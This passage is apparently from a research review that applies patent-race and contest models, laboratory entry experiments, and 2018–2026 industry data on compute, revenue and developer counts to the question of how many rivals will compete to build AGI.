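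In another version, by Lee and Wilde in 1980, firms pay for research month by month until one succeeds. More rivals make each firm work faster, because a firm that makes the discovery gives up its chance of making it later, and that chance is worth little when there are many rivals.

Vickers objects that these models don't really describe races, because a firm that has failed for ten years has the same chance of succeeding next month as an equally large firm that started yesterday.

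### How a small lead can end the race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* assumes instead that experience makes research more productive. Suppose two identical laboratories start a month apart. Either could profit alone, but both would lose money if neither quit before the discovery.

A laboratory with enough experience will stay in the race whatever its rival does, because its chance of success justifies the remaining cost. Suppose the leader reaches this point a month before the follower. The follower would then lose money by continuing, because the leader will never quit. The follower can foresee this, so it gives up at the start, even though discovery depends on luck and it would have almost as good a chance of getting there first. The same is true if the lead is only a day.

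The argument depends on the race being unprofitable for two laboratories. If the prize were large enough to cover both laboratories' costs until the discovery, the follower would stay in the race. This is a serious limitation for AGI, where the prize may be enormous.

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) model two unequal competitors who take turns moving toward a finishing line. Usually one of them gives up, and the other carries on as if it had never had a rival. Which one gives up depends on how much each values the prize, how patient it is, how efficient its research is and how far it has to go. In an example that Vickers works out, progress can rise with the square root of spending. In that case, if the competitors are equally patient, one that values the prize four times as much can win from up to twice as far from the finishing line. A rich government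 could therefore drive out a laboratory that was ahead of it.

### What keeps a follower in

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole) describes two ways a follower can keep a realistic chance of taking the lead.

One way to model the race is to split the research into stages. The follower may then be the first to make a preliminary discovery, which puts it ahead and may cause the former leader to quit. Depending on the costs and the prize, the follower quits at once, tries until a certain date or keeps going. A race to AGI that still needs a conceptual breakthrough would give followers this chance to overtake the leader.

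The other is to hide progress. Suppose each firm can advance one or two steps in a period, two steps cost more than twice as much as one, and each firm learns what its rival did only when the period ends. A follower one step behind can then catch up by taking two steps before the leader notices. For example, suppose the prize is worth 100, one step costs 4 and two steps cost 12, and the leader is three steps from the end while the follower is four. The leader takes one step 32 percent of the time and two the rest of the time. The follower quits 91 percent of the time and takes two steps 9 percent of the time. A follower two steps behind always quits, and in this model a larger prize doesn't change that.

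When firms learn of each other's progress faster, a smaller lead is enough to end the race. Followers might therefore give up sooner if laboratories could see each other's results immediately. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) studies the opposite case, in which firms keep their progress secret. When firms share a risk of disaster, as in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), fast news is useful for a different reason, because a firm can see its rival stop and stop too.

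Followers often slow down instead of quitting when research results are uncertain. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, find the same in a two-stage race. Counting only the laboratories that spend heavily could therefore miss a follower that is spending less while it waits for a lucky breakthrough.

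### Why a sponsor might want only two

Fullerton and McAfee ask how many contestants a sponsor should invite if it wants a certain amount of research for the lowest total cost. A single contestant does no research because it has nobody to beat. Two are enough to create competition, and each additional contestant adds an entry cost that the sponsor ends up paying.

Suppose the sponsor wants 60 units of research and each contestant has an entry cost of 4. With two equal contestants, the sponsor must offer a prize of 120. Each contestant expects a profit of 26, which the sponsor can take back as an entry fee, so the research costs the sponsor 68. With five contestants, the prize need only be 75, but each contestant expects to lose 1, which the sponsor must cover, so the total is 80. Fullerton and McAfee prove that two contestants are also cheapest when firms are unequal, provided that each added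 firm's costs, relative to the average of those taking part, are at least as high as the previous one's.

The sponsor has to turn contestants away, since a prize of 120 would attract five if anyone could enter. Nobody controls entry to the AGI race in this way, so the result doesn't predict that only two teams will race to build AGI.

In *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026), contestants pay to draw ideas of random quality, and the best idea wins. The sponsor should invite two contestants if they can draw as often as they like, but more if they can make only a few draws and a rare idea may be far better than the rest. A government that wanted a breakthrough by a deadline might therefore prefer to fund many laboratories.

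### Copying, and the best reason to expect few rivals

Sutton's argument gives the strongest reason to expect few rivals. An entry cost limits the field only if it grows with the prize. A small lead drives out followers only if they can't jump ahead and, in some models, only if the race would be unprofitable for two competitors. In Sutton's argument, escalating budgets can keep the field small however large the prize becomes, even if competitors don't observe each other's progress. The argument also allows for several competitors, so it fits Naudé and Dimitri's estimate of half a dozen better than a model that leaves only one. But it holds only if spending strongly affects who wins, and nobody has measured the strength of that effect (r) for AGI.

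For escalation to drive out smaller laboratories, copying must also be difficult. A laboratory gains little by outspending its rivals if they can reproduce its improvements a few months later for much less money. The incentive to escalate then disappears, and smaller laboratories can stay in the race.

Copying can lower entry costs, but it also makes winning less valuable. If latecomers could enter for 4 instead of 25 by imitating the leaders, a prize of 100 would support five teams instead of two. If copying also reduced the prize to 30, there would be room for only two.

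The patent-race models mostly assume that followers learn nothing from the leader and that losers get nothing. Jennifer Reinganum's model is an exception, as Vickers notes, because it lets losers imitate the discovery immediately at no cost and gives them some reward. He drops this feature to compare her model with others. Fudenberg and his coauthors accept that patents don't usually prevent imitation, and require only that arriving first brings a distinct jump in reward. But in their model, a follower still has to build up its own experience. If it could copy the leader's, a small lead would no longer be a reason for the follower to quit.

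Leaders have some control over how easy they are to copy. Korinek and Vipra report that most AI laboratories used to share their findings about model design quite freely, but stopped as competition grew fiercer. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer whose published tools help customers adapt its model but also make a rival's model easier to adopt. In some conditions, the developer does best to publish less. Secrecy makes copying harder, but it can also hide how far ahead the leader is, which gives followers less reason to quit.

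## What people do in contest experiments

Contest models predict that weaker contestants will stay out, and they also predict how many contestants will enter. In laboratory experiments, weak contestants mostly stay out when they face a much stronger rival and only the winner is paid. The predicted number of entrants is much less accurate, usually because more people enter than predicted.

Business statistics can't settle either point. *Explaining excess entry in winner-take-all markets* (Laferrière, Staubli and Thöni, 2022) cites a finding that 61.5 percent of new US manufacturing plants had left the market after five years. Entering might still have been reasonable if the survivors earned enough. An experimenter sets the prize and the rules, so he or she can calculate how many people should enter.

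### Do weaker contestants stay out?

In *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) asked students at Purdue University to add up sets of five two-digit numbers by hand for five minutes. Each of 69 students first did this for $0.40 per correct answer, and they got 9.6 right on average. In six later rounds, they saw the piece-rate scores of three earlier students and chose between the piece rate and a contest against those three. The contest paid $20 to the best of the four in half the rounds, and divided $20 among them in proportion to their correct answers in the other half.

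| Rivals | Best rival's score, on average | Entered for a single prize | Entered for a shared prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than the participant | 8.4 | 91% | 93% |
| Stronger, but no superstar | 16.4 | 25% | 43% |
| Including a superstar | 22.0 | 7% | 51% |

Almost everyone avoided a superstar when there was a single prize. This is good evidence that a dominant rival deters entry, but the superstars scored more than twice as much as the average participant. Naudé and Dimitri's model and the all-pay auction both predict that even a slight disadvantage against the teams ahead can keep a team out. The students responded more gradually to differences in strength, and a quarter of them entered against clearly stronger groups. Some of these entries may have been sensible, since scores varied between rounds and the weaker person sometimes won.

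Sharing the prize brought in weaker students without putting off stronger ones. Contestants solved 1,509 problems when the prize was shared and 1,077 when it was not, mostly because sharing drew more entrants. If AI companies divide a market according to the quality of their systems, weaker companies have more reason to stay than in a race with one winner.

Cason and colleagues also estimated what each student could have expected to earn from the option they turned down. By this measure, 36 percent of decisions to enter were mistakes, compared with 8.5 percent of decisions to stay out. But they cite a 2007 study by Wieland Müller and Andrew Schotter in which people of low ability dropped out more than theory predicted.

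The students competed against recorded scores, so one student's entry couldn't affect another's chances. The experiment therefore shows whether people stay out when they face a stronger rival, but not how many enter when everyone decides at once.

### How many people enter?

In *Excess entry in an experimental winner-take-all market*, Fischbacher and Thöni (2007) put 129 students in Zurich into groups of 7 or 11. In each of ten rounds, everyone decided at the same time whether to enter a market or take a payoff that averaged 45 points. The computer picked one entrant at random to win a prize, and the other entrants got nothing. The prize grew more slowly than the number of entrants, so an entrant could expect 51.7 points if three people entered and 43.8 if four did. Three people should therefore enter, or as many as 3.8 on average if people randomize.

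An average of 4.11 people entered in groups of 7 and 5.32 in groups of 11. The equilibrium number of entrants hardly depends on group size, because extra people should stay out. The experiment suggests that a larger pool of potential entrants leads to more people entering, even when the prize is too small to support them.

Laferrière and colleagues repeated the game with 154 students in groups of 14 and added a version in which the entrants split the prize equally. On average, 6.08 people entered when one person took the whole prize and 4.39 entered when they shared it. Cautious people should have entered the single-winner version less often, because it was riskier and entering was worth the same on average in both versions. With six entrants, each could expect about 33 points, well below the 45 for staying out. By the last rounds, entry had fallen close to the equilibrium in the sharing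 version but was still too high in the single-winner version.

Entrants in these experiments made no further choices after entering. Morgan, Orzen and Sefton (2010), in *Endogenous entry in contests*, added a lottery contest in which entrants chose how much to spend. They recruited 102 students at the University of Nottingham, who played 50 rounds in fixed groups of six. In each round, a student could take 10 points or compete for a prize of 50 points in some sessions and 200 in others. Entrants gave up the 10 points, which correspond to the entry cost in Fullerton and McAfee's square-root formula. The formula predicts two entrants for the 50-point prize, since √(50/10) is about 2.2, and four for the 200-point prize.

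| Contest | People who could enter | Equilibrium entrants | Actual entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random winner | 7 | 3 to 3.8 | 4.1 |
| One random winner | 11 | 3 to 3.8 | 5.3 |
| One random winner | 14 | 3 to 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Equal shares | 14 | 3 to 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Lottery contest, small prize, last 25 rounds | 6 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Lottery contest, large prize, last 25 rounds | 6 | 4 | 3.7 |

The larger prize attracted more entrants, but fewer than could have gained by entering. In the last 25 rounds, students in large-prize contests with four entrants earned about 6 points more than those who stayed out, yet groups more often had three entrants than four. With the small prize, even two entrants earned slightly less than they would have by staying out, yet groups often had three.

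Other experiments with entry decisions fit this pattern. In *Contests with entry fees*, more people entered than predicted in four of the five cases where the equilibrium had some but not all people entering. *Information Disclosure in Contests with Endogenous Entry* reports that fewer people enter when staying out pays more, as theory predicts. The models are therefore better at predicting whether a change will attract or deter entrants than at predicting how many people will enter.

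### Why too many people enter

Overconfidence is the best-known explanation for excess entry. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, Camerer and Lovallo (1999) let students enter a market with a limited number of profitable places. The highest-ranked entrants shared $50 and every other entrant lost $10, so entrants as a group broke even when there were five more of them than places. More people entered when a test of skill determined the ranking than when chance did. The effect was stronger among people who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, apparently because they overlooked that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason.

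The founders of an AI laboratory have also chosen a contest that they think suits them. But later experiments by Don Moore and Daylian Cain, described by Laferrière and colleagues, found excess entry only when the test was easy, not when it was difficult. People tend to underestimate how they compare with others on hard tasks. If AGI seems hard to potential entrants, overconfidence may add fewer competitors than the original experiment suggests.

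Grieco and Hogarth offer an explanation that doesn't rely on overconfidence. They argue that people like uncertain bets when the uncertainty is about their own competence, and report an experiment that supports this.

Neither account can explain the excess entry in Zurich, where the computer picked the winner at random. The students there hadn't underestimated the competition either. In groups of 7, they guessed on average that 3.49 others would enter, and the actual average was 3.52. In 402 of the experiment's 1,290 decisions, a student entered while expecting at least four others to enter, which made entry worth at most 38 points.

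Random mistakes explain only part of the result. If people chose at random, half of each group would enter, or 5.5 people in a group of 11 and 3.5 in a group of 7. Mistakes could therefore have produced the crowding in the larger groups, but they would have left the smaller groups with fewer than the 4.11 entrants that Fischbacher and Thöni observed. A taste for risk didn't explain the result either, since students who said they would pay more for a lottery ticket were no more likely to enter.

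Fischbacher and Thöni suspected that people enjoyed competing or felt they could influence the draw. Laferrière and colleagues tested both ideas. They let students choose a lucky symbol for a separate lottery and bid to keep it, although every symbol had the same chance. Students who bid more, and so seemed to believe more in their own luck, didn't enter the market more often. To test whether people enjoyed competing, the experimenters had 53 new students make the same choice alone, with the number of entrants taken from earlier sessions. These students had nobody to beat, but they took the risky option 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 45.8 percent in the original game.

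The results did fit another explanation, that people give too much weight to small chances of a large payoff. With six entrants, each has a 17 percent chance of winning 200 points. Someone who treated that as a 23 percent chance would find entry slightly better than a sure 45. In a further experiment, Laferrière and colleagues measured how participants weighed probabilities, and found that those who overweighted small chances accounted for most of the excess entry. A race to AGI offers an even larger prize at uncertain odds, so the same bias could lead teams to enter when they would do better to stay out.

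### How much they spend

Contestants also usually spend more than the equilibrium predicts. Morgan and colleagues list 26 versions of the lottery contest from earlier experiments in which everyone was equally strong and nobody chose whether to enter. Spending exceeded the equilibrium in 23 of them, and the median was about 180 percent of the predicted amount. The median falls to about 137 percent without the ten versions that come from a single study in which people played only once. Laferrière and colleagues also cite a 2015 survey by Emmanuel Dechenaux, Dan Kovenock and Roman Sheremeta for the general finding that contestants overspend.

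If two equal teams competing for a prize of 100 each spent 180 percent of the equilibrium amount, they would each spend 45 instead of 25, and each team's expected profit would fall from 25 to 5. Their total spending of 90 is closer to the break-even spending of the teams in Naudé and Dimitri's model than to the 50 they would spend if each maximized its own expected profit.

Anyone who foresaw this overspending should be more willing to stay out, so fewer people should enter. In Nottingham, this didn't happen quickly. During the first ten rounds, pairs competing for the small prize of 50 spent about 34 each, or 68 together, but excess entry continued. By the last ten rounds, they were spending about 18 each, still 41 percent above the equilibrium, while groups of four competing for the large prize were within 3 percent of it. Practice therefore corrected much of the overspending, but laboratories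 racing to AGI wouldn't have 50 rounds in which to learn.

A wish to beat other people explains spending better than it explains entry. Morgan and colleagues point to a 2010 experiment by Sheremeta in which people paid to win a prize worth nothing. But they show that a simple wish to earn more than the rest of the group would raise spending in their own experiment by 20 percent, whatever the prize. That is too little to explain what pairs spent competing for the small prize, and too much to explain what groups of four spent competing for the large one. Later work by Sheremeta, which Laferrière and colleagues cite, found that impulsiveness was the main cause of overspending.

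### Experiments framed as AI races

Two studies from 2026 present the contest as a race between AI companies. Every player in both studies had to take part, so the results show how people behave during a race but not who would choose to enter one.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired people online and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points but could lose everything in a setback, a risk the loser did not face. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied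 by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They found no difference. Nor did a player's general attitude to risk predict their choices. Unsafe choices do seem to have been more common at 10 percent, a condition the researchers added later. (One figure caption reverses this comparison, but the test statistics and the discussion agree on the direction.)

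The maximum risk may have mattered so little because the rules make a single unsafe step tempting in every version, even though a high maximum discourages repeated risk-taking. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Safe. The other can win by choosing Unsafe once, which brings a setback risk of only 10 percent even when the maximum is 90 percent. This player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both always choose Safe and split the prize.

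Players' choices depended more on what had just happened in the race. Among players who had chosen Safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. The p-value, the probability of a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, was 0.048 in one version of the analysis and 0.113 in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were further behind were estimated to be less likely to choose Unsafe again. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and they warn that the associations may not be causal.

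The effect, if real, might not come from a fear of falling behind. A player who expects to lose has little reason to choose Safe, because Unsafe pays more in every round and only winners face a setback. A trailing AI company might reason the same way if its failures would do it little harm. But the experiment doesn't include harm to anyone else, which is the main worry about an unsafe race to AGI.

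In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models and extended it to races with up to five companies. The share of unsafe choices didn't rise or fall steadily as the number of companies grew from three to five, and the pattern differed from model to model. The models could often recall the rules but still lose track of the race or miscalculate payoffs. Describing the game differently could also change their later choices.

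The version with more companies also changes what each player earns. If everyone chooses Safe, each company gains about 0.33 points per round in a race of three but loses 0.2 in a race of five, and its share of a tied prize falls from 33 points to 20. A difference in behavior between the two races could therefore come from lower payoffs rather than more rivals. The researchers don't claim to have measured the effect of adding a competitor.

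### Students, boards and governments

The stakes in these experiments were small. The average participant earned $22 at Purdue and about £11 in Nottingham, including money that didn't depend on winning. A board deciding whether to spend billions has advisers and months to think, so there's little reason to expect it to overspend by the same percentage as a student.

The equilibrium's failure to predict the number of entrants is more informative. The students knew the prize, the rules and how many others might enter, and some had 50 rounds to learn. AI developers know much less about the value of AGI or their chances of building it, and they can't practice. If an exact prediction fails under the easier conditions, there is little reason to trust the exact number when a model predicts two or three AGI teams.

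Larger stakes could weaken or strengthen some biases. Companies can check their calculations, which should reduce simple errors. But nobody can tell a board its true chance of building AGI, so overconfidence can influence the decision more than it did when the computer announced the odds. Boards also spend shareholders' money, and the students spent points that the experimenters had given them, so neither group is quite risking its own savings.

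In all the entry experiments, students who stayed out were no worse off when somebody else won, and paying them more wouldn't change that. But a state that stays out of a race to AGI may fear that a rival will use the technology against it, and a company may fear losing its existing business. These fears give them a reason to enter even when they expect to lose money. An experimenter could test whether such losses draw people in by fining everyone who stays out whenever another player wins.

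## How many serious rivals there have been, 2018 to 2026

In 2018, Naudé and Dimitri estimated that about half a dozen teams could seriously compete to build AGI, and they didn't expect the number to grow much. At the end of 2026, that estimate looks about right. Five American developers probably have more computing power than any other developer, and several Chinese developers are some months behind. But two of the five didn't exist in 2018, and other reasonable ways of counting give 41, 64 or 72 rivals.

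### Patents and projects

In 2018, Naudé and Dimitri used US patent applications in machine learning, which Amazon, IBM and Google dominated, as evidence of how many serious contenders there were. They acknowledged that this left out Chinese companies such as Tencent and Alibaba, but still thought there were no more than about six.

Patents are a poor guide to who is trying to build AGI. Many machine-learning patents cover narrow products, and a laboratory that keeps its methods secret, or publishes them freely, may hold very few. OpenAI was already working on AGI in 2018 but wasn't one of the three leaders. Google is the only company from that group that is also among the five with the most computing power today. Annual patent applications grew about 18-fold between 2000 and 2015, so organizations other than the leaders were also doing plenty of research.

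The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* lists 72 active AGI projects in 37 countries. The researchers searched journals, conference papers, the web, a database of companies and a code-sharing site. They consider 72 a lower bound because their first survey found 45 projects in 2017, and better methods later showed that at least 70 had been active that year. Of those 70, 57 were still active in 2020, along with 15 new ones.

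The survey counted 72 active teams, but the largest had more than 100 times as many people as the smallest, and half a dozen is a guess at how many could win. Naudé and Dimitri's mathematical result is about active teams, and it implies that the weaker ones spend nothing. The survey would be strong evidence against that if all 72 teams were racing, but many may not have been. The goals they stated most often were to benefit humanity and to advance knowledge. A university group can advance knowledge without coming first, and the contest models leave out that kind of reward.

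There are far fewer rivals if we count states instead of laboratories. GCRI found no large government projects in 2020. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe a widespread American belief that the United States is racing China. They also note that a congressional commission called in 2024 for a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. But they think China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, only one state may be committed to the race.

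The count depends as much on the threshold as on the definition. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from a research organization that tracks the AI industry, counts models instead of companies. The first model in its data to use more than 100 trillion trillion operations in training was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. The report projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. If only models trained with more than a tenth of the computing used in the largest run of their time are counted, the historical median is three a year and the central projection for 2030 is 11. The relative threshold suits a race better, because a model that would have led the field three years ago isn't a serious rival now.

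### Computing power

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of SpaceX) as the developers with the most computing power in 2025 and 2026. Epoch AI also counts some laboratories with fewer chips but competitive models, such as the leading Chinese ones, as frontier developers. Epoch AI began with American companies because it knows them best.

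Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how much compute each of the five had at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Computing power, end of 2025 (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Just under 2 million |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Roughly 1 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
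| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million |

The figures for Google and Meta assume that each laboratory had about half of its parent company's AI chips. These figures are very uncertain because both companies also use AI chips to recommend content, and Google rents many to customers. All five figures include computing used to serve users as well as computing used for research.

Together the five probably had less than half of the world's working AI chips, so in principle a new rival could still rent a large number, though that may not last. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic started with a fifth of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled theirs every year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80 percent of it within five years. The price of renting a chip had already risen by about 30 percent in 2026, and the two companies were the most likely cause. The contest models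 hold the cost of research fixed, but in this race the leaders' spending raises it for everybody else.

Spending is growing fast. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, so the gap between them is closing.

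### Capability

The Chinese developers belong on the list if rivals are judged by the quality of their models. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at cybersecurity tasks. It scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. The gap may be larger or smaller in other fields.

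Many more developers sell models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses sales data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can switch between companies' models by changing one name in their code. The data cover models from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. Over roughly the same period, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis listed models from 64 developers. But the ten best-selling models took 88 percent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in a typical week.

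| What counts as a rival | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that dominated US machine-learning patents | To 2018 | 3 |
| Serious contenders, as Naudé and Dimitri estimated | 2018 | About 6 |
| Projects working on AGI | 2020 | At least 72 |
| Developers on Artificial Analysis's lists | 2024–2026 | 64 |
| Developers in the OpenRouter sales data | 2024–2026 | 41 |
| Developers with the most computing power | 2025–2026 | 5 |

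Adding a few Chinese laboratories to the last row gives roughly eight to eleven serious rivals, a little above the forecast. If a lag of six months rules out winning, there are five or fewer.

### Who joined and who fell back

The number of serious rivals has stayed stable, but the companies in the group have changed a lot. Anthropic, founded in 2021, and xAI, founded in 2023, both entered against much richer companies, as did the Chinese start-ups DeepSeek and MiniMax. The start-ups Inflection AI, Adept and Character.ai dropped out of the leading group in 2024 through the deals that Korinek and Vipra describe.

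Anthropic is the clearest case of a follower that stayed in and caught up. In both 2024 and 2025, its cloud computing bill was only a little over 40 percent of OpenAI's. In the first three months of 2026, its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. Some patent-race models in which a small lead makes the follower quit imply that Anthropic should have given up years earlier. Those models assume that the race can't be profitable for two laboratories, but Anthropic's investors evidently believed that it could.

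In late 2025 Mark Zuckerberg tried to bring Meta back into the race by offering leading researchers enormous pay and promising "industry-leading levels of compute". In May 2026, Epoch AI still described the company as spending heavily to catch up.

xAI is harder to classify. In 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data center, Colossus 1, to Anthropic, along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. A laboratory that rents its chips to a competitor looks as if it is leaving the race, but xAI was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents, twice what it had in total at the end of 2025.

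The deal also shows that spending on AI isn't entirely lost if a team falls behind. In Siegel's version of the all-pay auction, letting losers recover part of their costs doesn't change who enters, but it leads entrants to spend more. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. When a laboratory rents one, the owner bears much of the risk and can look for another tenant.

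### One prize or many?

Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly close to $45 billion by May 2026, OpenAI's was also in the tens of billions, and China's six leading AI firms together earned about a tenth as much as those two combined. So the market for AI models is not winner-takes-all at present. A race to AGI could still be, because the single prize in Naudé and Dimitri's model is a system that dominates all the others, and today's revenue is closer to their second prize.

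The prizes companies win today don't last long. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of revenue on OpenRouter halves about twelve weeks after its launch period and falls by 96 percent in a year. Newer models from other developers take about four-fifths of what it loses (or two-thirds, under a narrower definition of a leading model). But the market grew so quickly that a typical model still on sale after a year earned only 8 percent less than before. If the market had grown only as fast as the largest developers' total revenue, that model would have earned 67 to 78 percent less.

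These rates describe customers who can switch easily. Companies with long contracts probably switch more slowly. Even on OpenRouter, the rate depends on the task. A leading model's share halves in nine weeks for programming and seven months for role-play, but doesn't fall at all for translation.

A developer's know-how lasts longer than its models. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries into its next versions loses roughly 40 to 50 percent of its value each year. That advantage is worth having, but it doesn't keep rivals out permanently. So far the industry looks more like a series of short contests than a single one, and a team that loses one can compete in the next.

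AGI might end the series of contests. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, Sytsma (2026) models a leading economy and a follower, and asks when the leader's advantage becomes permanent. Copying by the follower tends to close the gap. But better AI gets used more, and that use produces experience that improves the AI further, which tends to widen the gap.

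In a simplified version, the follower has two gaps to close, one in the quality of its AI and one in how widely that AI is used. Suppose the gaps are equal and each would shrink by 20 percent a year on its own. If each also adds a tenth of its size to the other every year, both still shrink, but by only 10 percent a year. If each adds three-tenths, both grow by 10 percent a year, and the follower never catches up.

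Sytsma therefore concludes that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement, could make a lead permanent but isn't necessary for it. Across thousands of simulations under widely varying assumptions, some leads fade and others turn into extreme dominance. The model assumes that AI can replace all human labor and stays under control. It can't show which outcome is more likely, because nobody has measured the feedback well. The OpenRouter data are evidence that leads currently fade, at least among companies.

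Teams respond to what they think the prize is, and many of them may believe there will be one winner. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this will spend as if the race were winner-takes-all, even if it isn't.

### What it costs to follow

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare OpenAI with two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they went public in January 2026. The final training run produces the released model. The rest of the R&D compute spending goes on experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

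| Developer | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

If about nine-tenths of OpenAI's bill paid for finding out what works, a follower that could learn the answers from OpenAI might avoid most of that spending. Denain and Wu reason that final training runs should then make up a larger share of a follower's spending. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which a company can use to train a model to imitate Claude. But without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

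The totals seem more informative than the shares. OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax, yet Z.ai was later only six or seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. Evidently, a company can stay about half a year behind the leaders for much less money than it takes to lead.

It also pays much less. The six leading Chinese firms together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, so the average Chinese firm earns about a thirtieth as much as the average of those two. Research costs and revenue are therefore both roughly thirty times lower. The comparison is crude, because the figures come from different years and only partly from the same companies, but it suggests why the followers haven't disappeared. In the square-root formula for entry, a contest with a thirtieth of the prize and a thirtieth of the entry cost supports as many teams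 as the original.

Whether these followers are rivals for AGI depends on how long the leader's advantage lasts. If leads fade, a laboratory six months behind will have AGI six months later and can share the market. If the first AGI makes its owner's lead permanent, the follower's low costs won't help it unless the leader stalls long enough for it to catch up.

### Profits, losses and goals

It is hard to tell from companies' accounts whether they mainly want to win, like the teams in Naudé and Dimitri's model, or to make as much profit as possible.

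Anthropic's revenue may cover its computing costs. If its revenue grew at a steady rate during the first quarter of 2026, it took in about $4.4 billion, compared with computing costs of roughly $3 billion. That left about $1.4 billion for everything else, including staff. OpenAI is clearly spending more than it takes in. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had third-quarter revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion.

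A loss of that size doesn't show that OpenAI would rather win than make money. At the third-quarter rate, it would lose about $44 billion in a year, which would be a sensible price for a 5 percent chance at a prize worth $1 trillion. A company can satisfy the break-even constraint while losing money every quarter until the race ends. To tell whether OpenAI is trying to win or to make money, we would need to know how much its last billion dollars of spending adds to its chance of success, and no company publishes that.

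Google and Meta can use income from other businesses, such as cloud computing and advertising, to support an AI laboratory that doesn't cover its costs. The break-even constraint may therefore not force out a weak laboratory with a rich parent, which could explain why Meta stayed in after falling behind. But in June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter.

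Economists also disagree about whether the companies spend too much. The BIS model of AI investment implies that they do, but Zhang and colleagues find that developers invest too little. These economists estimate that the harm a new AI model does to rivals by taking their customers is three-quarters as large as the benefit buyers get beyond what they pay. Their result depends on simplified assumptions about how buyers choose and how developers set prices, and it leaves out any risk of disaster.

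### Which model fits

Naudé and Dimitri's main model fits worst, even though their forecast did well. It allows only one active team unless the leaders are exactly tied, but at least five teams are active. The all-pay auction predicts five competitors if the market has room for four dominant companies, but nobody knows how many it has room for.

The lottery contest between nearly equal, profit-seeking teams fits best. Estimates give Google DeepMind about 30 percent of the five developers' total computing power and xAI about 10 percent. If difficulty is zero and a team's chance of winning is proportional to its spending, the model produces this threefold gap when DeepMind's ceiling on success, divided by its unit cost, is 28 percent higher than xAI's. At higher difficulty, a smaller difference is enough. So modest differences in strength can explain both why several teams compete and why some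 are much larger than others.

Sutton's argument about escalating budgets also fits, since revenue and spending have grown enormously while the leading group has stayed about the same size. But escalation can't be too strong, because if r, which measures how decisive spending is, were much above 1.1, a team with a tenth of total spending would lose money on average. At 1.1, about ten equal teams can compete without losing money on average. This calculation assumes that xAI has to break even, but as part of SpaceX it may not have to.

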